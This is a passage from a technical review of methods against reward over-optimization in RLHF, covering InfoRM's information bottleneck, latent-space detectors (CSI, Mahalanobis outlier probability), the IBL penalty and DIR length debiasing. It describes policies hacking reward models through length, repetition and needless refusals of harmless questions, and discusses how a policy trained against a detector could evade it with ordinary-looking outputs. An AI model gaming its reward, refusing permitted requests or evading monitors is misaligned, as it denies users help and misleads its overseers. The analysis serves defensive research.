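The same arithmetic shows how a bottleneck could remove length bias. A code that records which response is longer also carries up to 0.69 nats about the pair, which gives a penalty of 0.069 at β = 0.1. Length improves prediction by only 0.035 nats on RLCD and 0.0065 on WebGPT, so dropping it improves the objective. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.0069, so keeping length improves the objective on RLCD and makes almost no difference on WebGPT.

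The bottleneck would also discard a genuine but weak sign of quality, because the objective favours features by how well they predict the preference label for the information they take up. The label is the objective's only evidence of what people value, so a spurious feature that predicts it well will survive. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out that reliance on length is hard to avoid for this reason, since the detailed answers that people prefer also tend to be longer.

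There is a second gap between the latent KL and the information it stands for. For one component of the code with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cost is

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

With μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, this is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or about 2.32 nats. The mean accounts for 2 nats, and the narrow spread for the other 0.32.

If every response received that same mean and standard deviation, the component would carry no information, but the penalty would still be 2.32 nats. If half the responses had a mean of 2 and the other half −2, the component would carry 0.69 nats of information and the penalty would still be 2.32. The difference between the penalty and the information measures how far the overall distribution of codes is from a standard Gaussian. An unused component has no penalty if its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 for every response.

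The effect of β on this component is easiest to see by comparing it with the preference loss, which is 0.69 when the reward model gives both responses in a pair the same reward.

| β | Cost of the component for one response | Cost for both responses in a pair | Highest average latent KL per pair at the optimum, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.046 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.0023 | 0.0046 | 693 |

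The last column comes from comparing the best reward model with one that gives every response the same score and a standard Gaussian code. The second model has a latent KL of zero and a loss of 0.69. The best model's total loss can't be higher, so β times its latent KL is at most 0.69. At β = 0.1, this limits a pair's latent KL to that of one and a half components like the one above, out of 128, so most components must stay close to the standard Gaussian. This assumes the latent KL is summed over components, as in the formula. If an implementation averaged over the 128 components instead, the same β would be 128 times weaker.

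The latent KL applies only to responses in the training comparisons, so a policy can later write a response whose code lies far from anything the reward model has seen. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF (2025)*, which extends the work, found that the codes of hacked responses lie far from those of the SFT model's responses. The latent KL also doesn't cap the reward, because g can still turn a modest change in the code into a large change in the score.

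Miao and colleagues also give a theoretical bound on generalization error, the gap between the loss on the training data and the expected loss on new data from the same distribution. The bound grows with the mutual information between the text and the code. PPO moves the policy away from that distribution, so whether compression helps there has to be tested by experiment.

### Results against a gold reward

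The simulation follows the design of Gao and colleagues, which uses one large reward model, called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model here is built on Vicuna-7B, a chatbot fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA 2. The policy is a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, and the proxy reward models are Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

All the training data comes from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating RLHF. The SFT model was trained on 10,000 demonstrations and the gold model on 20,000 comparisons. For each instruction in those comparisons, the SFT model wrote two new responses and the gold model labelled the better one. The proxies were trained on these labels, either unchanged or with 25% flipped. PPO then used another 20,000 instructions, once each.

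With the standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score fell in the later stages of PPO while the proxy score kept rising, and flipped labels made this much worse. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout, with or without flipped labels. InfoRM also reached a higher final gold score than the standard reward model at the sizes tested. Miao and colleagues found that adding the bottleneck helped more than enlarging the proxy, and that larger InfoRM models did better than smaller ones.

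The resistance to flipped labels fits the theory. A random flip is unrelated to the text, so a reward model can fit it only by memorizing details of that particular pair. A bottleneck penalizes this memorization because it takes a lot of information about the input and predicts very little.

They then compared InfoRM with the policy KL penalty, using the 1.4-billion-parameter proxy and flipped labels. Raising the penalty's weight made PPO with the standard reward model more stable up to a weight of 0.001. Larger weights restricted the policy and lowered the final gold score. InfoRM did better than the standard reward model at every weight they show. In a similar experiment, Coste and colleagues used a weight 200 times larger, 0.2, for a single reward model. The right weight depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between reward models, so these weights don't transfer from one paper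 to another.

In another test, PPO used instructions from Flan, a different collection of tasks, while the proxy reward models were still trained on AlpacaFarm comparisons. The final gold reward dropped a lot with the standard reward model but stayed relatively stable with InfoRM. This is probably the most relevant result in the simulation, because it tests the proxies on prompts from outside their training data. But the gold model was also trained only on AlpacaFarm, so its judgements on Flan may be less reliable too.

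The curves cover only one pass of PPO through its instructions, in batches of 16, or about 1,250 batches, so they would not show a decline that set in later. Every experiment also used the same random seed, because repeating them would have been too expensive. Eisenstein and colleagues found differences between seeds, so one run per setting can't separate the effect of the bottleneck from luck, although the advantage did hold across several proxy sizes and both sets of labels.

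### Seven-billion-parameter models judged by GPT-4

For more realistic tests, Miao and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons. For dialogue, the comparisons came from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, and Vicuna-7B was both the SFT model and the basis of the reward model. For summarization, they used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, to cancel any bias toward the response shown first.

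The table shows the InfoRM policy's lead over each alternative, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. AlpacaFarm is the out-of-distribution test because the dialogue models were trained only on Anthropic's data.

| Opponent | Anthropic helpful | Anthropic harmless | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no RLHF | 41.0 | 40.5 | 28.7 | 63.6 |
| Standard reward model | 42.5 | 40.9 | 21.6 | 58.8 |
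| Standard, with policy KL penalty | 29.5 | 32.9 | 12.2 | 58.8 |
| Ensemble | 19.3 | 33.4 | 12.4 | 50.9 |
| Weight averaging | 15.6 | 37.1 | 1.1 | 44.8 |

InfoRM won more comparisons than it lost in every cell of the results table. Against weight averaging on AlpacaFarm, though, it won 30.3%, tied 40.5% and lost 29.2%, which is effectively a draw. Even with 1,000 prompts, the standard error of that 1.1-point difference would be about 2.4 points.

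InfoRM's lead over every other opponent was also smallest on AlpacaFarm. This is awkward for a method meant to generalize better, since its advantage should be largest away from the training data. The reason may be that RLHF on Anthropic's prompts changes the answers to AlpacaFarm's prompts less, so the methods have less room to differ. InfoRM's smaller lead over the SFT model on AlpacaFarm fits this explanation.

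InfoRM's large lead over the standard reward model on the helpful conversations comes partly from how badly that baseline did. InfoRM led the policy trained on the standard reward by 42.5 points and the SFT model by 41.0, so the standard policy was about as easy to beat as one with no reinforcement learning. The policy KL penalty, which adds very little overhead, narrowed the gap to 29.5 points.

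Miao and colleagues gave the other methods a fair chance. They tried three learning rates for each of the main alternatives and five weights for the policy KL penalty, and reported the strongest version of each. The outcome depended heavily on these settings. InfoRM led weight averaging on AlpacaFarm by 1.1 points when weight averaging used its best learning rate and by 27.2 points when that rate was doubled, so testing only the higher rate would have shown a clear win for InfoRM.

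Combining InfoRM with weight averaging worked better than either method alone. On AlpacaFarm, a policy trained with both beat one trained with weight averaging alone by 37.9% to 21.1%, whereas InfoRM alone only tied with weight averaging. This makes sense if the two methods remove different errors. Averaging reduces quirks that appear in only some training runs, while a bottleneck penalizes any feature that uses a lot of information for little predictive gain, even if it appears in every run.

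The accuracy of the reward models followed a similar pattern:

| Held-out comparisons | Standard reward model | InfoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful | 73.62% | 73.72% |
| Anthropic harmless | 72.26% | 72.65% |
| AlpacaEval | 65.38% | 66.63% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 40.63% | 46.87% |

Compressing the text into 128 noisy numbers did not reduce accuracy on the two familiar datasets. It raised accuracy on unfamiliar data, by about one point on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and by six on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Accuracy is weak evidence of robustness to optimization, but a reward model that ignores details of its training set should show roughly this pattern.

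Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 rather than people to compare the outputs, relying on earlier findings that its judgements are close to human ones. They report that the win rates changed with the wording of GPT-4's prompt. They tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters and describe much larger models as unexplored. The tested models are small by 2026 standards, and the 2024 results give little evidence of how strong a bottleneck a much larger reward model would need. Papers on newer reward models have used InfoRM as a baseline.

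### Length and needless refusals

To check whether InfoRM filters out spurious features, Miao and colleagues measured average response length during training on about a dozen sets of prompts. Policies trained on InfoRM produced considerably shorter responses than those trained on the standard reward model.

This fits the arithmetic for weak length signals, but it is indirect evidence, because a policy that had changed less overall would also have lengthened its answers less. The equal-length comparison that Singhal and colleagues used would have been more informative. Measuring the correlation between InfoRM's reward and length directly would also have helped.

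The other spurious feature Miao and colleagues examined is excessive caution. Refusing is often the right response in a dataset full of harmful requests, so a reward model can learn to score refusals highly in general. In one example, a user who is thinking of getting a chinchilla asks for information about the animals. The policy trained on the standard reward model without a KL penalty declines on ethical grounds and repeatedly advises the user to seek support. The InfoRM policy describes the animal's habits, diet and need for space. Another user asks whether cars imported from Japan or South Korea are more valuable than others, and again only the standard policy without the penalty refuses. With the penalty, the standard policy answers both questions normally. Miao and colleagues say that the bottleneck significantly reduced such refusals, but they support this with selected examples and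 give no refusal rates.

### Choosing β without a gold reward

InfoRM adds two settings, β and the number of components in the code. Miao and colleagues chose β from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the number of components from 32, 64 and 128. In a simulation, researchers can compare these options by gold score. Real training has no gold score, and accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor substitute because even removing the bottleneck changes it by only a fraction of a point.

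One alternative is to train a policy with each setting and have a model judge compare it with the SFT model. On Anthropic's harmless conversations, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with β = 0.1 and 128 components. Both are the largest values on the list, so the best setting may be outside it. The calculation with 25% flipped labels suggests that β can't usefully go much above 0.1 when the labels are noisy, because at about 0.19 the penalty on even a perfect code for the right answer exceeds the benefit.

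The other option, proposed by Miao and colleagues, is to compare the codes of the policy's responses after PPO with those of the SFT model's responses, and choose the setting with the smallest shift. In their experiments, this was also the setting that GPT-4 preferred. The method needs neither a gold reward nor a judge, but it still takes a full PPO run for every candidate setting.

A small shift is not a safe criterion on its own, because a policy that learned nothing wouldn't move at all. Shifts are also hard to compare across values of β if each reward model measures distances in its own latent space. A larger β pulls all the codes towards the same standard Gaussian, so the distances between them can shrink even if the responses are just as bad. Dividing each shift by the typical spread of the SFT model's codes would make the comparison fairer. The agreement with GPT-4's verdicts is reassuring,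 but it comes from one dataset and a handful of settings.

In their digit experiments, Alemi and colleagues noticed another possible guide to choosing β. At intermediate values, averaging predictions over 12 random codes gave better results than using one, and models were most accurate at roughly the β where that benefit disappeared. One could look for this point using only the training data, before running PPO. Alemi and colleagues did not study this further, and the β that gives the most accurate predictions may not give the reward that best withstands optimization.

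## Using the latent space to detect and penalize over-optimization

InfoRM computes every reward from a short code, usually 128 numbers, which developers can inspect. In 2024, Miao and colleagues found that over-optimized responses tend to have unusual codes, and they built a warning signal on this pattern. Developers could use it to spot over-optimization during training without a gold reward. Their 2025 extension, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, uses a different measure of how unusual a code is and also penalizes the policy for producing unusual codes.

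### Where hacked responses land

Finding where hacked responses fall in the latent space first requires labelling which responses are hacked. The dialogue experiments had no gold reward, so GPT-4 did the labelling. The prompt gives it one query and one response and lists three faults: severe repetition, refusing a harmless question out of excessive caution, and drifting far from the topic. GPT-4 answers yes, no or invalid.

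Miao and colleagues then ran responses from before and after RLHF through InfoRM's encoder and plotted the codes with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together. When the policy was trained on a standard reward model, most of the responses GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay well away from the SFT model's responses. A policy trained on InfoRM produced far fewer of these outliers. They saw the same pattern on sixteen sets of prompts and with several values of β and several code lengths.

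In the first of these tests, InfoRM only monitors the policy, whose reward comes from a different model. A developer could therefore use InfoRM to monitor training on any reward model, but would have to train InfoRM as well.

The 2025 extension repeated the analysis with four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on fifteen sets of prompts, and the hacked responses were outliers in every case. The policies were trained only on Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts and then tested on the fifteen sets, so these aren't sixty separate cases of over-optimization.

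The pattern was much weaker without a bottleneck. In a standard reward model's latent space, the codes were more scattered, and some groups of outliers contained responses that GPT-4 labelled normal. The team concludes that only InfoRM's latent space is suitable for detection. They base this on a visual comparison of plots, and InfoRM differs from the standard model in both its narrow layer and its latent KL term. Testing a standard reward model with a 128-number layer and no latent KL term would show which of the two matters.

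### The Cluster Separation Index

The 2024 paper turns the plots into a number, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI), in three steps:

1. Group the policy's responses into clusters by their codes, using a standard algorithm called DBSCAN, and find the centre of each cluster.
2. For each centre, find the nearest SFT response and measure the straight-line distance dᵢ to it.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, nᵢ, and add up the results: CSI = Σ nᵢdᵢ.

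Suppose 80 of 100 responses form a cluster whose centre is 0.5 from the nearest SFT response, and the other 20 form a cluster whose centre is 6 away. The CSI is 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 6 = 160. If all 100 had stayed in the first cluster, it would be 50. Because the index is a sum, testing twice as many responses roughly doubles it, so values can be compared only if they come from the same test prompts.

On Anthropic's helpful prompts, the CSI of the policy trained on a standard reward model jumped between training steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared in the plots, and stayed high. With InfoRM as the reward model, the CSI stayed much lower.

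DBSCAN gives all points outside any dense group a single "noise" label, and the published pseudocode treats each label as a cluster. If stray responses lay on opposite sides of the SFT responses, their average could fall in the middle and add almost nothing to the index. The CSI is therefore better suited to a policy that produces mostly one kind of bad answer than to one that produces many.

Miao and colleagues also give a rule for stopping training automatically. At each evaluation, it divides the latest change in the CSI, up or down, by the average of all earlier changes. If the ratio is above 10, training stops.

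If ten earlier changes in the CSI averaged 2, a jump of 25 gives a ratio of 12.5 and stops the run. A jump of 15 gives 7.5, so training continues. That jump raises the average to 3.2, so a further jump of 25 gives a ratio of only 7.9. The CSI has then risen by 40 over two evaluations without stopping the run, even though a single jump of 25 would have stopped it. A steady rise never triggers the rule either, because each change is about the same size as the ones before it. The 2024 paper describes the rule but doesn't show how well a policy performs when the rule stops its training. It acknowledges that the monitoring lags behind training and requires generating responses to a test set each time.

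### Measuring distance by the SFT model's own spread

Straight-line distance treats every direction in the latent space alike, even if SFT responses vary widely in one and hardly at all in another. The 2025 extension uses Mahalanobis distance instead:

D(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

Here s is the code of a response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the SFT responses' codes. If the components are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each component's deviation by its standard deviation before computing the distance.

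Suppose the code has two uncorrelated components, and SFT responses have a mean of (0, 0) and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Code | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Straight-line distance from the mean | 3 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.5 | 4 |
| Share of SFT responses at least this far out, if Gaussian | 32% | 0.03% |

A is further away than B in a straight line, but about a third of SFT responses are at least as unusual as A, while almost none are as unusual as B.

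On Llama2-7B with AlpacaFarm prompts, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses from the others. Straight-line distances for the two groups overlapped heavily, and cosine distance, which compares only the codes' directions, was close to zero for nearly all responses. This casts some doubt on the CSI, which uses straight-line distance, although the CSI measures from cluster centres to the nearest SFT response rather than from single responses to the mean.

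Mahalanobis distance also removes the differences in scale that made shifts hard to compare across values of β.

### The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability

If the SFT codes follow a Gaussian distribution, their squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per code component. This gives each response a p-value, the probability that an SFT response would be at least as far from the SFT mean. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01.

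In two dimensions the p-value is exp(−D²/2), so a response counts as an outlier at the 1% level if its squared distance exceeds 9.21. Response A has a squared distance of 2.25 and B has one of 16, so only B is an outlier. If 5% of a policy's responses resembled B and the rest resembled ordinary SFT responses, the MOP would be about 6%, because 1% of the ordinary ones would also cross the threshold. In 128 dimensions, the squared distances of SFT responses average 128, and the threshold is about 168.

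In practice, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* adds two steps to the calculation, both mentioned in footnotes. It first transforms the codes with a mapping that preserves local structure and makes hacked responses stand out more. It also keeps only the samples inside a high-probability ellipsoid, to make the distribution closer to Gaussian.

Because of the filtering, the 1% threshold no longer corresponds to 1% of ordinary SFT responses. If the filter removed the outermost 5% of SFT responses in the two-dimensional example, the rest would have about 16% less variance. This would inflate the distances, so about 2% of ordinary SFT responses would cross the threshold. The MOP can still show a sudden change during training, but its value isn't a calibrated rate of hacking.

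In the team's runs, the MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply for policies trained on a standard reward model. It was lowest for policies trained on InfoRM. The MOP also helped in choosing β. On Llama2-7B with helpful prompts, it rose late in training when β was below 0.1 and stayed low at 0.1 and above, and GPT-4 win rates were highest at 0.1.

The extension also tests early stopping and, unlike the original paper, reports results. Stopping a standard Llama2-7B run when the MOP rose produced a better policy than either finishing the run or training with a policy KL penalty. These tests used Anthropic's helpful prompts and AlpacaFarm. The extension reports no early-stopping result for the harmless prompts, where over-optimization was worse.

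### IBL: charging the policy for unusual codes

A developer who can measure how unusual a response is can also subtract that amount from its reward. The extension calls this penalty Information Bottleneck Latent regularization, or IBL. The policy then maximizes the average of

r(x) − γ · D(s)

where r(x) is InfoRM's reward for text x, s is its code and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-dimensional example with γ = 0.1, A loses 0.15 and B loses 0.40. If both scored 0.3 more than an ordinary response at the mean, A would still be worth producing and B would not.

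The policy KL penalty discourages changes in the probability of each word, even when the new wording means the same thing. IBL lets the policy reword an answer freely as long as its code stays close to the codes of SFT responses. IBL also adds little computation, because μ and Σ are computed once, before training, and InfoRM already produces the code to score the response.

The IBL formula penalizes each response separately for its distance from the mean, although the extension describes IBL as working on the whole distribution of responses. With 128 components, an ordinary SFT response is typically about 11.3 from the mean, which gives a penalty of about 1.1 at γ = 0.1. A response exactly at the mean has no penalty. IBL therefore favours responses that are more average than the SFT model's own, and a policy whose codes were all at the mean would have zero penalty even though its distribution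 looked nothing like the SFT model's. The extension reports that IBL made responses shorter without lowering win rates, but doesn't test whether it also made them less varied.

Another limitation is that the penalty is proportional to the distance rather than its square. Suppose the reward is a linear function of the code, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward among SFT responses. Moving a distance D from the mean in the best direction then raises the reward by σD and the penalty by γD. If σ = 1 and γ = 0.1, a response at a distance of 10 gains 10 and loses 1, and one at 20 gains 20 and loses 2, so the policy always does better by going further. A penalty on the squared distance would eventually outweigh the gain.

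InfoRM's reward isn't exactly linear, and the policy can only reach codes that some text produces. But the calculation suggests that IBL works mainly by discouraging responses like B, which add little reward for their distance. It also suggests that the right γ depends on the spread of the rewards. On Llama2-7B, hacking still occurred when γ was below 0.1, and 0.1 gave the best win rate. A reward model with a different scale would probably need a different γ.

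### The argument from pessimism

Pessimistic reinforcement learning judges a policy by the lowest reward that is plausible given limited data. The extension claims that IBL is equivalent to this approach within InfoRM's latent space.

The proof assumes that the reward is θ · s, for a vector of weights θ and a fixed encoder. Training gives an estimate θ̂, and the true weights lie somewhere in a region around it. The shape of that region depends on Σ, because comparisons provide little evidence about weights on directions in which the responses hardly vary. With a constant B for the size of the region, the lowest plausible reward for a code s is

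θ̂ · s − √B · √(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s)

Measuring from μ instead of zero and replacing √B with γ gives IBL. On this view, response B is risky because the data contain little evidence about the value of its second component.

The proof's assumptions are stronger than they look. InfoRM computes its reward with a small nonlinear network. The proof also treats the two responses in each training comparison as independent draws from the SFT model. In the experiments, the comparisons came from Anthropic's dataset, whose responses other models generated. Both responses in a pair also answer the same prompt, so their codes are probably correlated.

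One step of the proof also fails in general. It replaces the single worst θ for the whole policy with the worst θ for each response, and treats the two as equal. Suppose a policy produces codes of (2, 0) and (−2, 0) equally often. Its average reward is zero for every θ, so no choice of weights makes the policy look worse than the estimate does. IBL still penalizes both responses, each for a distance of 1, so it is more pessimistic than the objective it is supposed to match. This also explains why it favours average codes. The proof gives a reason to expect a penalty of this form to help, but it doesn't establish an equivalence for the system the team trained.

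### InfoRM's losses on harmful requests

The 2025 experiments include a serious failure of the bottleneck when used alone. The team trained policies on all four language models, using equal numbers of prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets. They tested the policies on held-out prompts from both datasets, on AlpacaFarm, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of harmful and adversarial requests not used in training the policies. GPT-4 again judged the responses.

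On Anthropic-Harmless with Qwen2.5-7B, the InfoRM policy won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% against a policy trained with a standard reward model and a policy KL penalty. With Llama3-8B, it won 25.1% and lost 27.3%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it also lost to that policy more often than it won with both models. The table shows win percentage minus loss percentage against the KL-penalized standard policy.

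| Language model | Helpful: InfoRM | Helpful: with IBL | Harmless: InfoRM | Harmless: with IBL | PKU-SafeRLHF: InfoRM | PKU-SafeRLHF: with IBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 54.5 | 56.7 | 6.5 | 26.7 | 15.0 | 34.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.4 | 67.3 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 7.6 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.4 | 53.5 | −8.1 | 6.8 | −4.0 | 14.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 51.0 | 64.3 | −2.2 | 23.3 | −3.1 | 24.0 |

Even with 1,000 comparisons, the Llama3-8B loss on Anthropic-Harmless could be chance, but the Qwen2.5-7B loss would be hard to explain that way.

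InfoRM policies kept their lead over the SFT model during training on the helpful prompts and AlpacaFarm, as measured by win rate. On Anthropic-Harmless, their win rates declined late in training, which the extension describes as residual hacking. This problem was not visible in the 2024 simulation, where gold scores rose steadily.

The mix of training prompts seems to matter a lot. The extension includes a "low-risk" test with two helpful prompts for every harmless one. Its InfoRM results almost exactly match the 2024 dialogue results, so they probably come from the same runs. In that test, InfoRM led the KL-penalized standard policy by 33 points on Anthropic-Harmless, compared with 6.5 points for Llama2-7B trained with equal numbers of each prompt type. The 2024 model was a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so the comparison is fairly close, though not exact. If the prompt mix explains the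 difference, much of InfoRM's earlier success on harmful requests depended on training with fewer such requests.

Adding IBL turned all four losses into wins, and on Anthropic-Harmless it improved the margin against the KL-penalized standard policy by 15 to 26 points. Results changed much less on the helpful prompts, where InfoRM already did well.

InfoRM with a KL penalty is a better baseline for measuring what IBL adds, because InfoRM without IBL had no policy constraint in these comparisons, while InfoRM with IBL did. On Anthropic-Harmless, where over-optimization was worst, IBL beat the KL penalty by only 4 to 6 points across the four models, so an ordinary KL penalty would have given nearly the same result. On the helpful prompts, IBL led by 34 to 46 points.

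The large gap on helpful prompts seems to exist mostly because the KL penalty hurt the standard policy there. InfoRM with Llama3-8B led that policy by 20 points when it had no penalty and by 51 when it had one. The team adjusted the penalty's weight by hand, but a policy trained on both kinds of prompt has only one weight, and a weight high enough for harmful requests may be too high for helpful ones. IBL protected almost as well as the KL penalty on harmful requests without doing the same damage on helpful prompts. This is a useful result, though a KL penalty with a separate weight for each kind of prompt might also have achieved it.

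Without IBL, InfoRM beat three kinds of ensemble, as well as weight averaging, by at least 9 points on every test set and language model. However, its accuracy advantage over the standard reward model on unfamiliar comparisons shrank as the underlying language model improved. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, InfoRM improved on the standard model's 64.9% by 3.8 points with Llama2-7B, and on its 77.3% by 1.2 points with Qwen2.5-7B.

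### Does an unusual code mean a worse response?

Distance from the SFT model measures how much the policy has changed, and RLHF is meant to change it. If the SFT model answers dangerous requests and the trained policy learns to decline them, the new responses may well have unusual codes, and IBL would then penalize an improvement.

The best evidence against this worry is that the responses GPT-4 labelled normal mostly stayed close to the SFT responses, even after RLHF had improved the policy overall. InfoRM policies beat the SFT model in GPT-4's comparisons while producing few outliers, so a policy can improve a good deal without moving far. But "normal" only means that a response had none of three listed faults. Neither paper reports what share of outliers were good responses, or what share of hacked responses were not outliers. Human comparisons of the outliers with SFT responses to the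 same prompts would help estimate the first share.

Work on another form of pessimism shows that a policy can move a long way without getting worse. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model. They fine-tune it to lower the scores of responses that best-of-64 sampling picks, relative to SFT responses, while still fitting the human comparisons. They then ran PPO on Reddit summaries, with a language model judging the results against human-written ones:

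| Reward model | Policy KL penalty | KL divergence from SFT | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 9.2 | 40.2% |
| Ordinary | No | 192.6 | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 11.6 | 36.0% |
| Pessimistic | No | 114.0 | 40.8% |

Two of these policies moved very far from the SFT model, so a detector based on this distance would have flagged both, although only one collapsed. However, Xu and colleagues measured distance by output probabilities, which can change a lot even when InfoRM's codes do not move. Their result shows that this kind of distance is a poor sign of hacking, but leaves open whether latent distance is a better one. The distant policy that did not collapse also performed hardly any better than the ordinary one that stayed close, so a strict limit on distance would have sacrificed little performance in this test.

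### One judge for the labels and the win rates

The same version of GPT-4 labelled the hacked responses and judged the quality of the policies, so any blind spot it has would affect both the labels and the win rates. The extension nevertheless presents the labels as independent support for the win rates. For example, GPT-4 might fail to notice a confident false claim. The list of faults doesn't mention false claims, and GPT-4 could also prefer the response that makes one. If that response's latent code also looked ordinary, all three measures would miss the false claim.

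The codes don't depend on GPT-4, so their agreement with its labels is evidence that InfoRM picks up repetition, needless refusals and irrelevant answers. Neither paper reports human labels for the hacked responses. The gold scores in the 2024 simulation showed when over-optimization began, so they could have been used to check whether the CSI jumps early enough to serve as a warning, but neither paper reports this comparison.

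### When the policy trains against the detector

A detector is most reliable when the policy gains no reward by evading it, as when InfoRM monitored policies trained on a standard reward model. When InfoRM supplies the reward, the policy optimizes a score computed from the same codes that the detector examines. IBL goes further and directly rewards the policy for keeping its codes close to the mean.

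A low MOP is weak evidence that IBL works, because IBL penalizes the distance that the MOP is based on. The MOP would be low whether the policy had stopped hacking or had found bad responses with ordinary-looking codes. The encoder stays fixed while the policy trains, so the detector would never learn to recognize such responses.

The win rates and GPT-4 labels are better evidence, since the policy doesn't train on either. With IBL, GPT-4 labelled fewer responses as hacked, and the win rates on Anthropic-Harmless were steadier late in training. These results make it unlikely that the policies had learned to produce obvious faults that the encoder misses, at least within the one pass through the prompts that the team tested. A second InfoRM model, trained separately and used only for monitoring, would be a stronger check. If the second model's MOP rose while the first's stayed low, the policy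 would probably be exploiting the first encoder.

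## Spurious features that predict preferences, and how to remove them

An information bottleneck may keep information about spurious features such as length, flattery and tidy formatting, because they often help predict the preference label. A spurious feature can also take less information to encode than quality does, in which case stronger compression removes quality first.

### When compression keeps length and drops quality

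Suppose the longer response in a pair wins 70% of the time and the better-quality response wins 80% of the time. Length then accounts for 0.12 bits of the label's 1 bit of uncertainty, and quality accounts for 0.28. If their errors are independent, the two signals together account for 0.35 bits. Length therefore adds 0.08 bits to what quality provides, and quality adds 0.24 bits to what length provides.

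InfoRM adds a penalty of β for each bit of information the code holds about the text. If the code records each feature fully or not at all, and the bits for separate features add up, then recording which response is longer takes 1 bit. Recording which is better also takes 1 bit if the encoder has reduced quality to a single binary feature, but it might take 4 bits if the encoder needs separate components for correctness, relevance, safety and clarity.

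| β | Kept if quality costs 1 bit | Kept if quality costs 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | both | both |
| 0.07 | both | length only |
| 0.10 | quality only | length only |
| 0.15 | quality only | nothing |
| 0.30 | nothing | nothing |

At β = 0.10, recording quality in 4 bits gains 0.28 but incurs a penalty of 0.40, while recording length gains 0.12 and incurs a penalty of 0.10. With penalties in this ratio, no value of β produces a code that records only quality. For that, the penalty for quality would have to be less than about three times the penalty for length. A real encoder can also record a feature with some noise, which makes these thresholds less sharp, and nobody knows the true penalties.

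Keeping both features is also unsafe. The Bradley-Terry reward that best fits these labels adds log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, for better quality and log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, for greater length. A policy that can't easily write a better answer can still gain 0.85 by writing a longer one.

### DIR: a charge for a named bias

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, which Li, Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, raises this objection to InfoRM. General compression can't guarantee that a bias disappears, they argue, because nothing in the objective refers to the bias. Their method, DIR, charges only for information about a bias that the developer has named:

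maximize I(P; X) − λ · I(P; b)

Here P is the reward model's predicted preference, X is the prompt with both responses, and b is the bias attribute, such as whether the preferred response is longer.

As in InfoRM, the first term becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The second takes two steps. The reward model computes P from its last hidden states H, so P can't contain more information about b than H does. To estimate the information in H, they train a small two-layer classifier q(b|H) and compute

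average of log q(bᵢ|Hᵢ) − average of log q(bⱼ|Hᵢ)

The first average uses each pair's own attribute, and the second uses the attributes of all pairs in the batch. If the classifier can't predict anything about b from H, the two averages are equal and the penalty is zero. If b is balanced and the classifier is always 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.88 nats, although the classifier extracts only 0.37 nats of information about b. The estimate is an upper bound only when the classifier is close to the best possible one. With a weak classifier, the penalty can be near zero while H still contains the bias.

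Training alternates between the two networks. The classifier learns to predict b from H, and then the reward model learns to predict preferences while making b harder to predict. The classifier's learning rate is 500 times the reward model's, which should help the classifier keep up. The printed formula for the debiasing loss has a minus sign that would increase the information about b, so the sign is worth checking when reimplementing DIR.

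The developer assigns each training pair a category, b. Li and colleagues found exact token counts too hard to predict from H, so for length they record only whether the preferred response is longer. The classifier's input is the difference between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses.

Labelling pairs this way doesn't require the reward to be independent of length. Suppose the preferred response outscores the rejected one by 2 points on average, whether it is the longer or the shorter of the two. Then b can't be predicted from the gap. But if longer responses win 70% of pairs, they still score 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 points higher on average. DIR discourages the reward model from being more confident when the longer response wins, which is a weaker requirement than zero correlation between reward and length.

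### Length after reinforcement learning

For the length experiments, Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward model on 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork preference dataset. On RM-Bench, a public test of reward models, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.533 to 0.468. This was the lowest correlation among the methods they compared, but the change was small. The share of the variation in reward that length accounted for fell from 28% to 22%.

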